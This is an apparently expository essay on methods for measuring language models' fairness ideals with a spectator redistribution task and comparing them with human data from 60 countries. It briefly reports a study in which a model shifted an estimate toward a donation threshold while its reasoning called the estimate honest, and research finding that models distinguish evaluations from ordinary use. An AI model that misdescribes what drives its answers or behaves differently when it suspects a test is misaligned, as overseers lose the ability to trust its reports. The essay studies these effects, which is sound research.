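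A model's explanation can influence which option it chooses only if the model writes the explanation before the option number. Models that reason before their visible answer do so whichever order the prompt asks for, so the order should matter less for them.

Reasoning before answering can change a model's choices greatly or hardly at all. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. In Huang's dilemmas, maximum reasoning moved Claude Opus 5's average position by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it made the model's answers more consistent across question formats. Across the ten models, reasoning changed the biases in their answers but didn't reliably remove them.

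A model's reasoning can also misdescribe what drives its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, an estimate below 40 million would send a donation to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A model that cites productivity to explain a (5,1) split may likewise have chosen it for another reason. A better test is to vary the suspected factor and see whether the split changes.

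### When the model knows the experiment

A model trained on reports of spectator experiments could reproduce their typical result without applying any fairness ideal. It would split the money equally after a lottery and give more to the better worker after a contest. *Machine Spirits* (2026) gave several frontier models the instructions of a published asset-market experiment. Models including o3 and GPT-5 Mini identified the paper and its authors, and usually its main findings. None of them gave the correct size of the price bubble. They mostly guessed 100 to 300, when the real figure was near 1,000.

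A model that recognises a game isn't necessarily reciting what it learned about it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name a game didn't predict any of its behaviour in the tests.

A better check keeps a familiar game but changes its payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player offers part of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, which made it profitable to reject anything lower. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were using the human threshold. R1-Distill, the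 only reasoning model in the group, rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

In a similar test using the spectator task, the prompt describes the usual productivity contest, then adds that a software fault assigned the scores at random. A model that repeats the published pattern gives worker A more, while a meritocratic model divides the money as it does after a lottery.

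A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently for that reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use. This distinction needn't affect the split, but two anonymous workers and seven numbered options do look like a test. Three changes make both the experiment and the test harder to recognise:

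- **A new cover story.** Two divers count starfish for a survey, and one of them receives the whole payment. A new story may change little. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), recasting a public goods game as a community project moved Llama 3.3 70B's average contribution only from 18.71 to 18.79 out of 20.
- **Unfamiliar amounts.** A total of 8.40 dollars in steps of 1.40 offers the same seven shares as 6 dollars in steps of one. Amounts can still have an effect of their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling payoffs changed cooperation in opposite directions in different models. Luck and Merit should therefore use the same amounts.
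- **Ordinary office work.** The model receives a payroll spreadsheet and a request to correct the date format, add up the hours and fill in two missing bonuses that must total 84 dollars. A note explains that Ines won the bonus in a draw, or that she completed more pages than Tomas, and that the company has no rule about sharing it.

Betley and colleagues used a similar disguise. They gave coding agents a spreadsheet of texts to grade, all written by one model but labeled as the work of different models. Every agent graded texts higher when they were labeled as the work of a more capable model. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. In the office version, the bonus may be meant to motivate people, so if a model splits the money differently than in the standard task, the cause could be the different moral situation as well as the less obvious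 test.

### A factorial test

To separate these influences, the researcher varies them independently and tests every combination:

| Factor | Versions | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the gap | Lottery, productivity | Moral fact |
| Paraphrase | 10 | Presentation |
| Initial winner | Worker A, worker B | Presentation |
| Start of the option list | 7 rotations | Presentation |

This gives 2 × 10 × 2 × 7 = 280 prompts, and sampling five responses to each gives 1,400 responses. Each option also gets a random letter, so that a preference for a letter isn't mistaken for a preference for a position in the list.

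Every paraphrase needs to appear with both causes. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) produced paraphrases by translating prompts through a series of languages and back into English, then discarding any whose meaning had changed. This method makes a researcher less likely to choose wordings that favour a preferred result.

Each combination of answer format and reasoning setting needs its own run, because changing either may change what the experiment measures, as Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The model either chooses from a menu or writes the amounts itself, with reasoning on or off, which gives four runs of 1,400 draws each. Written amounts need no option list, so those runs use 40 prompts with 35 draws per prompt.

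The researcher should also check that the model understands the task. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nearly all experiments on language models leave out the comprehension questions common in human studies. The researcher could ask the model, in separate conversations, what caused the gap and what each worker would receive under a particular option.

### Splitting the variance

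Kunievsky and Evans divide the variation in a model's answers into the parts due to what the user wants, how the user phrases it and what remains when the prompt stays the same. The same method works for implemented inequality, *I*. With *c* for the cause of the gap and *w* for the wording, including names and order,

Var(*I*) = Var(E[*I* | *c*]) + E[Var(E[*I* | *c*, *w*] | *c*)] + E[Var(*I* | *c*, *w*)].

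The terms are the variance between the averages for the two causes, between wordings with the same cause, and between draws from the same prompt. The usual measure ignores direction, so *I* should be negative in any draw where the model gives the initial winner less than half.

Suppose an invented model always chooses (3,3) or (6,0), and the researcher takes 100 draws for each of four wordings and two causes. Average implemented inequality then equals the share of draws that choose (6,0):

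| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Merit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The overall average is 0.4, and the variance has three parts:

- **Cause:** the two averages each lie 0.1 from 0.4, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01.
- **Wording:** within each row, the averages lie 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 from the row's mean, so the variance is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09)/4 = 0.065.
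- **Residual noise:** a cell with average *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the mean over all eight cells is 0.165.

The total variation is 0.24, of which the cause accounts for 4 percent, wording for 27 percent and noise for 69 percent. With wording 1, the usual estimators classify the model as 80 percent egalitarian and 20 percent meritocratic. With wording 4, they classify it as 60 percent libertarian, 20 percent egalitarian and 20 percent meritocratic.

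The model's general tolerance of inequality depends on the wording, but the merit effect, which measures its response to the cause of the gap, is 0.2 with every wording, close to the American figure of 0.195. A model therefore isn't necessarily ignoring the cause when the cause explains only a small share of the variance.

If the Merit row instead read 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, all three parts of the variance and the average merit effect would stay the same. But the merit effect would be 0.8 with wording 1 and −0.4 with wording 4, so the model would have no consistent response to merit. The researcher should therefore always report the merit effect for each wording alongside the variance shares.

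The average effect is also less certain for the second model. Treating all 400 draws per cause as independent gives a standard error of 0.034 for both models, but the second model's four effects vary so much that its standard error across wordings is 0.29, larger than the average effect. Messing found the same problem in real data on safety and political ideology, where conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. In the safety data, however, wording explained less than 0.5 percent of the variance, far less than the choice of model to judge the answers. A small pilot can show which factor matters before the researcher pays for the full test.

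Too few draws per prompt can make wording look more important than it is. With five draws per cell, chance alone would give the cell averages a variance of about 0.05 in this example, even if wording had no effect. The researcher has to subtract that amount, as a standard analysis of variance does. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses the term "sampling fallacy" for the mistake of taking only one draw per prompt, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of wording from chance. Beyond a modest number of draws per prompt, adding new wordings is more useful than adding draws, because even a million draws from the same four wordings would leave the second model's merit effect uncertain.

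## Comparing a model with people in 60 countries

If a model divides money consistently across wordings, a researcher can check which people, if any, divide it similarly. The best data for this comparison come from *Fairness Across the World*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published online in September 2026. Almås and colleagues gave the spectator task to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together have about 80 percent of the world's population.

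### The task in the Gallup World Poll

Almås and colleagues added the task to the 2018 round of the Gallup World Poll, which surveys representative national samples. According to their study registration, the experiment ran from July 2018 to March 2019. Most countries had about 1,000 spectators, with larger samples in China (over 3,600), India (3,000) and Russia (2,000). A typical country therefore has about 330 answers for each of the three treatments. The workers came from the same online marketplace regardless of the spectator's country, and the researchers adjusted the amounts for each country's purchasing power.

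Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that implemented inequality across all countries was 0.366 in Luck, 0.678 in Merit and 0.417 in Efficiency. It was therefore 85 percent higher than in Luck when performance caused the gap, and 14 percent higher when redistribution destroyed money. The 85 percent is a relative rise in the index and corresponds to a merit effect of 0.312. Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, warns against reading it as the share of people who supported unequal pay. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, a preview of the results, found that the cost of redistribution raised implemented inequality in only about a third of the countries.

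The preview also explains how to estimate the fairness types. If *e*ₗ is the share of spectators who split equally in Luck and *e*ₘ the share who do so in Merit, then:

- **Egalitarian:** *e*ₘ
- **Meritocratic:** *e*ₗ − *e*ₘ
- **Libertarian:** 1 − *e*ₗ

These shares always add up to 100 percent, so there is no "other" type. Someone who moves only 1.50 dollars to the lottery's loser counts as libertarian, whereas the estimators for the earlier American and Norwegian data would have counted that person as "other". Applying the new formulas to the earlier data raises the American libertarian share from 29.4 to 46.5 percent and the Norwegian share from 13.8 to 21.6 percent. A model's shares are comparable with a country's only if the same formulas produced both.

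The published worldwide estimates are 37 percent meritocratic, 37 percent libertarian and 27 percent egalitarian, according to Rutar (2026) in *The world's inequality paradox*; they total 101 because of rounding. The published article may not have kept the preview's formulas. On the three-option menu, mean inequality in Luck equals the share choosing (6,0) plus half the share choosing (4.5,1.5). If 37 percent accepted some inequality and the mean was 0.366, fewer than 2 percent can have chosen the middle option, assuming both figures weight people in the same way. In the earlier American sample, about 17 percent of the Luck group chose something in between. Perhaps the short menu pushed people to the extremes, or the article calculates the types differently. It is therefore safer to score a model with the article's calculation than with the preview's.

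### Norway at one end, China at the other

In draft slides from October 2020, Almås and colleagues ranked the 60 countries by implemented inequality in each treatment and by the size of the merit effect. The table shows the ranks of six countries, with 1 being the least inequality or the smallest effect.

| Country | Luck | Merit | Efficiency | Merit effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 1 | 57 |
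| Canada | 2 | 42 | 6 | 60 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 26 | 50 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 29 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 58 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 | 2 |

Norwegians and Canadians accept almost the same amount of inequality after a lottery, but Canadians accept far more than Norwegians after a performance contest. Americans rank in the middle of the countries for inequality accepted after a lottery and near the top after a contest. Bangladesh, India and China all have small merit effects, for different reasons. Spectators in China left large gaps after both the lottery and the contest, while those in Bangladesh left the smallest gaps of any country after a contest, which suggests that many of them are egalitarians.

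The ranks in the middle of the list are unreliable. Neighbouring countries often differ by less than the sampling error. The draft's merit effect for the whole sample was also 0.259, well below the published gap of 0.312, so some of the analysis must have changed. The two ends of the list are more reliable. Rutar quotes the published article as finding that people accept inequality from luck most in China and least in Norway.

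The published type shares differ widely between countries. The meritocratic share is 70 percent in Canada, 68 percent in Australia and 65 percent in Italy. The libertarian share is 71 percent in China, 64 percent in Vietnam and 63 percent in Uganda. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, co-author Bertil Tungodden says that the libertarian view was most common in China and India, and calls Norway meritocratic rather than egalitarian. His description of Norway fits the table, since Norwegians' choices changed a great deal when performance replaced the lottery, though it surprises many people who know the country for its welfare state.

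Richer countries tend to be more meritocratic. In the 2022 preview, the correlation between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its national income per person was 0.619, with a standard error of 0.103. Income accounts statistically for about 38 percent of the variation in that share (0.619²). Almås and colleagues suggest that people may adopt the view that makes their own institutions seem fair, or that meritocratic voters may build meritocratic institutions. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Other national traits are also correlated with income. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* describes the meritocratic countries as more democratic, more equal and more individualistic. Rutar reports that the meritocratic share is 40 percentage points higher, and the libertarian share 30 points lower, at the most individualist end of the scale than at the most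 collectivist end.

### A model's place in the triangle

Because the three shares add up to 100 percent, every country is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a population in which everyone has the same type, and a country lies closer to a corner the larger its share of that type. With the egalitarian corner at (0, 0), the meritocratic one at (1, 0) and the libertarian one at (0.5, 0.87), a country with meritocratic share *M* and libertarian share *L* lies at

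*x* = *M* + *L*/2, *y* = 0.87*L*.

A researcher can add a model to the same picture. For a distance, a simple choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

*d* = ½(|*E*₁ − *E*₂| + |*M*₁ − *M*₂| + |*L*₁ − *L*₂|)

The value of *d* runs from 0 to 1. If *d* = 0.2, at least 20 percent of one population would have to change type for the two to match.

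This comparison uses the invented model from the earlier worked example, which split equally in 85 percent of Luck draws and 30 percent of Merit draws. The Norwegian and American rows come from the equal splits in the earlier two-country experiment.

| | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 30.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Norway | 35.6% | 42.8% | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
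| United States | 15.3% | 38.2% | 46.5% | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The distances, in percentage points, are:

- **Norway:** (5.6 + 12.2 + 6.6)/2 = 12.2, so *d* ≈ 0.12
- **United States:** (14.7 + 16.8 + 31.5)/2 = 31.5, so *d* ≈ 0.32

The model is much closer to Norway. The four-type shares that Almås and colleagues originally published, which include "other", give 0.14 and 0.30, so the choice of formulas doesn't change the order here.

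One known share is enough for a lower bound, because the distance can't be smaller than the difference in any single type's share. The model's libertarian share is 56 points below China's, so the model is at least 0.56 from China. Its meritocratic share is 15 points below Canada's, so it is at least 0.15 from Canada. These bounds only illustrate the arithmetic, because they combine two studies with different menus. A real comparison would use the model's answers to the three-option menu and data from all 60 countries.

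Even if the model's true shares were identical to the American ones, 200 draws and 333 Americans per treatment would give a distance of about 0.05 on average, because random errors in the shares never cancel in a sum of absolute values. To handle this, the researcher can resample the draws and the human answers with replacement a thousand times, recompute all 60 distances each time and count how often each country comes out nearest. If Norway is nearest in 40 percent of the resamples and the Netherlands in 35 percent, the researcher should name both.

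It also helps to compare the splits themselves, because the assumptions used to infer types from choices don't hold for draws from a model. In Luck, the invented model splits equally 6.6 percentage points more often than Norwegians and 31.5 points more often than Americans. In Merit, it splits equally 5.6 points less often than Norwegians and 14.7 points more often than Americans. Most of the difference from Americans therefore comes from lottery money, which you couldn't see from a single number.

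### What a nearest country can mean

For a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, the distance from a country is almost useless. A model that always follows the meritocratic pattern is in the meritocratic corner, so its distance from any country is 1 minus that country's meritocratic share. The nearest country is Canada, at 0.30, because Canada has the largest share of meritocrats. Any consistently libertarian model would likewise be nearest to China. For such models, it's clearer to report the type and how many people share it. A consistently meritocratic model matches about 70 percent of Canadians and 37 percent of people worldwide.

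A model could also match a country's shares exactly without resembling its people. For example, its draws might be 15 percent egalitarian, 38 percent meritocratic and 47 percent libertarian, which is almost the American mix. The American shares reflect disagreement between people, but the model's may come from a single system that applies different ideals on different draws, so that two workers in identical situations get different pay.

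National averages are also less reliable than a ranking of 60 countries suggests, because two surveys of the same country can differ more than surveys of two different countries. Preuss and colleagues analysed four American samples with the same estimators. Using all four types, the distance between the YouGov and New York Fed samples, whose menus differed slightly, is 0.33. The distance between the original American and Norwegian samples is 0.25.

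Groups within a country can be as far apart as countries are. The Cornell MBA students are 0.27 from the original American sample, slightly farther than the Norwegians are. By average implemented inequality, however, the students are much closer to other Americans. Preuss and colleagues put that gap at 26 to 34 percent of the difference between the United States and Scandinavia. The two measures give different results because so many students are classified as "other" without choosing extreme divisions. A researcher who says a model "divides money like an American" should therefore specify the sample and the measure.

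Even a close and reliable match doesn't show where a model's ideal came from. A model whose results are close to Norway's need not have learned from Norwegian texts or staff. Its developer may have rewarded polite, uncontroversial answers, which would produce equal splits after a lottery, and its training data may have included a lot of English text that praises hard work. To investigate this, a researcher could run the experiment on versions of one model saved at different stages of training. If the version trained only to predict text is far from Norway and the finished assistant is close, the later training caused the change, though the trainers may never have thought about lotteries or Norway.

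### Giving the model the same task as the people

The comparison is better the more closely the model's task matches the one people were given. In the 60-country version, people could either leave the earnings at (6,0) or redistribute, which led to (4.5,1.5) or (3,3). Telle and Tjøtta found that people leave the money alone more often when not redistributing is a separate choice, so a prompt that lists the three divisions as equal options is a different task. The model should also get the amounts used in each country, because a spectator in India, for example, didn't decide about 6 dollars converted at the market exchange rate.

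The default is the more serious problem because it could change the order of the countries as well as the distances. In the experiment by Valasek and colleagues, an equal default removed the difference between Americans and Swedes. Belguise and colleagues suspect that reluctance to change the starting division partly explains China's position. A model that resembles China under a (6,0) default might resemble a different country under a (3,3) default, and no 60-country data exist for the (3,3) version.

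Later work on children supports the contrast between China and Norway without removing this doubt. According to NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, 62 percent of adults in Norway and 19 percent in Shanghai fully equalised rewards between two children who had done the same task. In a related experiment, five-year-olds in China accepted almost as much inequality from luck as Chinese adults did, while Norwegian children accepted almost none, Tungodden told Science Norway. But in the adults' task, one child again started with the whole reward, so doing nothing meant accepting the largest gap.

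*Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a survey comparison with the United States and Germany in which people in China, much like Americans, considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. In the spectator task, however, people in China hardly distinguished performance from luck. The two findings can both be true if people hold a meritocratic view but don't act on it when real money is at stake, or if they consider different things when they think about the economy than when they divide money between two anonymous workers. A model's answers to opinion questions should therefore be compared with human opinion data, and its divisions of money with human divisions.

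The word "luck" may not be understood the same way in every country. Tungodden points out that some cultures have no concept of luck, because people there see a meaning in every event. A spectator who thinks fate chose the winner may believe the winner has a claim to the money, while a Norwegian wouldn't. The prompt should therefore describe what happened in every language, such as a computer picking one worker at random. The human answers are from 2018 and 2019, so a difference between them and a 2026 model's answers could partly reflect changes in people's views since then.

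### Asking in another language

The comparison so far measures the ideal that the model applies by default, because the model answered in one language and the prompt named no country. Two other measurements are easy to confuse with this one. A researcher can translate the prompt to measure how much the model's own choice depends on language. A researcher can also ask the model to choose as people in a named country would, which tests how well it predicts other people's choices.

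There is good evidence that the language of a prompt can affect a model's answers. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese emphasized relationships more and individual independence less, and relied more on context and less on abstract categories. ERNIE, a Chinese model, showed the same differences between the two languages. But none of the measures involved dividing earnings, so these results don't show whether a Chinese prompt would make a model leave more money with a lottery winner.

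*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared a model's answers with surveys from many countries. Translating the questions into a language didn't necessarily make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak it. Models have changed a great deal since then, but a model can still answer differently in Chinese without answering like people in China.

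Suppose that a Chinese prompt changes the invented model's shares from 30 percent egalitarian, 55 percent meritocratic and 15 percent libertarian to 27, 48 and 25 percent. A researcher could mistake this for a cultural shift because the libertarian share is now 10 points closer to China's 71 percent. The distance to Norway also falls, from 0.12 to 0.09, and the distance to the United States falls from 0.32 to 0.22. The model started unusually far from the libertarian corner, so moving toward that corner brings it closer to nearly every country. To claim an effect specific to China, the researcher should show that Chinese prompts bring the model closer to China than Norwegian, Hindi or Spanish prompts do.

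Language is also a clue about where the user lives. A model may apply the same ideal in every language and still adjust its answer to suit a user who is presumably Norwegian. Researchers can separate the effects of language and presumed country by using Norwegian and English prompts, each with and without a sentence placing the user in Norway. If the English prompt with the sentence gives the same result as the Norwegian prompt without it, the model may be responding to the presumed country. If the language changes the result but the sentence does not, that explanation becomes unlikely.

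Translation adds errors, since the word chosen for "productive" may suggest diligence in some languages. At least two translators should work independently on each language, and another should translate their versions back into English. If the independent translations lead to different splits, the wording has caused the difference.

### Imitating a named population

The instruction "answer as a randomly chosen adult in Norway would" tests whether the model can predict how Norwegians divide money. The result provides no evidence about how the model divides money when nobody assigns it a nationality.

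Naming a country in the prompt affects models' answers. In exploratory tests by Lu, Song and Zhang, asking a model to take the role of a Chinese person could shift its cultural tendencies. Durmus and colleagues found that asking for a country's perspective made the answers more like that population's, but that the results could reflect harmful stereotypes. In the spectator task, for example, a model told to be Norwegian might split the money equally in all 200 Luck draws. That would match the most common Norwegian answer but miss the 21.6 percent of real Norwegians who left some inequality in place.

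Manning and Horton (2025) take a more promising approach in *General Social Agents*. They built simulated participants from instructions that express a theory of behaviour, and fitted them to human data from a few related games. They then drew 1,500 games at random from a population of 883,320 new ones, for which no human data existed when they built the agents, and compared the agents' predictions with people's first moves. On average, the agents predicted better than game-theoretic equilibrium and better than the same kind of model without those instructions.

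The same approach would suit fairness types. To simulate Norway, a researcher could instruct about 36 percent of the agents to split equally whatever the cause of the inequality, 43 percent to correct only inequality due to luck, and 22 percent to leave earnings alone. This population would reproduce the Norwegian equal splits in Luck and Merit, but only because the researcher built those shares into it. Testing the simulation requires a case that was not used to build the agents, such as the Efficiency treatment. Real Norwegians implemented slightly more inequality in that treatment than in Luck (0.22 against 0.17), and the simulated ones should do the same. The equal default used by Valasek and colleagues would be a harder test, with simulated Americans, because the agents' instructions contain nothing about defaults.

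Manning and Horton succeeded with strategic games, where what a player should do depends on what others do. A spectator has no opponent, and the difficulty in simulating spectators is estimating how many people hold each ideal. The results therefore support the method more than they support the simulation of any particular country. A model's training data may also include coverage of the 60-country study that mentions Norway and China. If the model reproduces the results for those two countries but gets Bolivia and Kazakhstan wrong, it is probably repeating that coverage.

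The researcher should also ask the model directly what percentage of Norwegian adults would split the money equally after a lottery. A model may estimate 75 percent and still give the equal split in all 200 role-played answers. In that case, it can estimate roughly how Norwegians differ but doesn't reproduce those differences when it plays one Norwegian at a time.

### Whose answers should count

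A model's distance from a country describes how much the model differs from people there, but people easily mistake it for a rating of the model. Whether a model should be close to any population is a separate question with at least four defensible answers.

One option is to compare models with people in a single well-studied country. The United States is the obvious candidate, because several surveys there have used nearly the same task. Using one country makes results from different models comparable, which is useful in research. But the United States is a poor standard for how models should behave, because Americans' choices after a contest are far from typical and the American surveys disagree with each other.

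Another option is to use the country where the model's users live, on grounds of legitimacy. *A global geography of justice* argues that redistributive policies need public consent, and that a progressive tax may seem fair in Norway and unjustifiable in China. Similarly, if everyone concerned thinks a model has divided a bonus unfairly, the division will cause trouble even if philosophers would defend it. But a national average is a poor guide to what the people concerned think. By the three-type formulas, no type had a majority in the Norwegian sample, so a model that applied the most common Norwegian ideal would still disagree with most Norwegians. It's also unclear why the user's country should set the standard when the money goes to someone else. If a manager in Oslo asks a model to divide pay between two workers in Nairobi, the workers have at least as strong a claim to be heard.

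Matching a model to the world average avoids favouring any nation, but there are two ways to do it. The model could reproduce the mix of views by answering as a meritocrat 37 percent of the time, as a libertarian 37 percent and as an egalitarian 27 percent. This would represent everyone, but it would treat identical workers differently at random, which none of the three ideals allows. Alternatively, the model could choose what most people would want in each case. After a lottery, about 63 percent of people, the egalitarians and meritocrats, favour an equal split. After a contest, about 73 percent, the meritocrats and libertarians, accept a gap. A model that follows the majority in both cases is perfectly meritocratic, although only 37 percent of people are meritocrats. In China, the same procedure produces a libertarian model.

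The remaining position is that no population should be the standard, because a view doesn't become right by being common. If leaving everything with a lottery winner is unfair, it is unfair even in a country where 71 percent of people would do it. Defenders of human benchmarks can reply that nobody has settled which ideal is correct, and that a company shouldn't impose its own answer on a billion users. This is a strong argument for letting users see and change how a model divides money, but a weaker one for copying an average, because doing so would also impose a view on everyone who disagrees.

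Besides the spectator data, a model can be compared with people's opinions about inequality. Rutar notes that in most countries the most common opinion is that existing inequality is unfair and that the government should reduce it. Almås and colleagues find that people worldwide think luck plays a greater role than merit in creating inequality. A model that divides money as people in a country do may still give very different answers from theirs about redistribution.

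## Whether a fairness type is a stable trait of a model

Suppose a language model splits the 6 dollars equally after every lottery and gives the better worker 4 dollars after every contest, however the prompt is worded. The model may have a lasting disposition to correct for luck and reward performance, which the spectator task reveals. Or it may form its rule in response to this kind of prompt, and would follow a different one if the money were a prize or an inheritance.

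Sampling more answers to the same case or paraphrasing it can't show whether a model has a general fairness disposition or constructs its answer from the prompt, because both explanations predict consistent answers within the task. They predict different answers on other tasks. A model with a meritocratic disposition should also distinguish luck from performance when it divides a prize. If the model constructs its answer from the prompt, its split should depend more on what the new case resembles, such as a payroll decision or a family quarrel, than on its measured type. A model could also reliably reward performance at work and ignore it among friends, which would be a stable pattern that no single label describes.

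### How far types carry over in people

A person's fairness type is modestly related to their answers to other questions. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, analysed 1,975 responses from Americans, including 501 from people who took part a second time. Each respondent divided 4 dollars between two workers once after a lottery and once after a contest, so the researchers could assign each respondent a type. They classified 49.7 percent as meritocratic, 11.9 percent as egalitarian, 5.3 percent as libertarian and 33.1 percent as other. Respondents also rated redistribution in general and specific policies such as universal health care, and the researchers combined these ratings into one index.

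Egalitarians scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on this index than libertarians, nearly twice the difference between the lowest and highest income brackets (0.46). The gap between egalitarians and libertarians fell to 0.53 after adjusting for demographics, income and beliefs about the causes of inequality, and to 0.35 after also adjusting for political ideology. It was between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the adjustments, among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium who made hypothetical choices.

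Yet type accounts for only 4.1 percent of the variation in Americans' support for redistribution. Egalitarians and libertarians together make up just 17 percent of the sample, and people of the same type often disagree. Meritocrats disagree partly because they hold different beliefs about what causes inequality. Those who thought the main cause was luck supported redistribution about as much as egalitarians did, while those who thought it was merit were at least as opposed as libertarians. In a dissertation chapter on the same data, Harrs reports that type explains only 3.8 percent of the variation in these beliefs. In a related paper, Harrs attributes changes in Americans' support for welfare during the pandemic to changes in beliefs rather than fairness ideals. A prediction about a language model can fail for the same reason, so any new case should state what caused the inequality.

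Types predicted a choice much better when it closely resembled the original ones. Some respondents also divided money without knowing whether a lottery or a productivity contest had decided the earnings. Among those with one of the three named types, 92.9 percent moved an amount within the range of their two earlier transfers. This test was stricter for egalitarians and libertarians, who had to repeat the same choice exactly, than for meritocrats. A meritocrat who had moved 2 dollars after the lottery and nothing after the contest could move anything from 0 to 2 dollars and still be within range.

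The human types also seem to last. Among 499 people surveyed twice, about a year and a half apart, the type measured in the first survey predicted support for redistribution in the second almost as well as the type measured in the second. Either type alone explained about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in support, and the two together explained 9 percent. If people had made up their fairness views on the spot, the first measurement should have been a much weaker predictor. The improvement from using both suggests that each measurement is noisy.

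### From choice tasks to social dilemmas

For language models, the closest evidence on carry-over comes from tasks in which the model has a stake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 choice instruments, ten of them established in research on people. Most ask the decider to choose between allocations of money. The models also played three social dilemmas, which are games where individual and group interests can conflict:

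- **Public goods game.** Each token a player contributes increases total earnings but leaves that player with less.
- **Collective-risk dilemma.** Both players may lose money unless they contribute enough together.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** The players draw on a shared stock that can collapse if they take too much.

The researchers described preferences in every task with the same formula, shown here without a scaling constant:

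*U* = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)*X* + θₐ*Y*] − θₑ|*X* − *Y*| + θᵥ*E*

*X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is an environmental outcome. The model's choices depend on the weights it gives to money (θₘ), equality (θₑ) and the environment (θᵥ), and θₐ is the share of the money weight that applies to the partner's payoff. Separate parameters account for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat earlier actions.

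Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the two players' payoffs about equally in the choice instruments. But in every game they put almost all the weight on their own payoff (θₐ was close to zero). As a result, predictions from the choice instruments underestimated how much the models earned for themselves in all nine combinations of model and game. The comparison used only final rounds, so poor planning for later rounds can't explain the difference.

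The games predicted each other better. Abels and colleagues instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the formula to choices in one game and used it, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, the formula predicted the model's exact action more often than a benchmark based on the instructed priorities and perfect play.

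Some of this consistency must come from the instructions, which were the same in each game, but they can't account for all of it. The estimated weights on equality generally matched each other across games more closely than they matched the instructions, which suggests that models departed from their instructions in similar ways each time. The setting still mattered a great deal. When told to care only about the environment, the models averaged an environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma.

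How far this applies to fairness types is unclear. The instruments and games differed most in how models weighed their own payoff against someone else's, and a spectator has no payoff of its own. The formula also depends only on final outcomes, so it can't represent a meritocrat, whose division depends on whether luck or performance caused the gap. The study is a good reason not to assume that a type measured in a simple choice task will carry over to other settings, but a spectator's type might carry over better than these preferences did.

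### Stated and revealed ideals

It is easier to ask a model which ideal it applies, but its answer may not match its choices. Models in the kidney study rated a patient as responsible and then mostly allocated the organ at random. *Mind the Gap* measures how closely models' stated values match the values their choices reveal. Each model compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The study ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

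The correlation between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas depended heavily on whether neutral answers were allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its clear preferences were used to rank the values. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to around zero or below for many models, since too few clear choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model acts against its stated values or that it rarely makes a clear choice.

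Research on fairness should include "it depends" as an answer, because a meritocrat asked whether two workers should receive the same amount ought to say that it depends on why their earnings differ. The researcher should ask what the answer depends on and record that as part of the stated ideal.

Telling a model to follow its own stated values does not reliably make its choices match them. When the researchers put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt, the match improved for a few models but worsened for many, including the Claude models.

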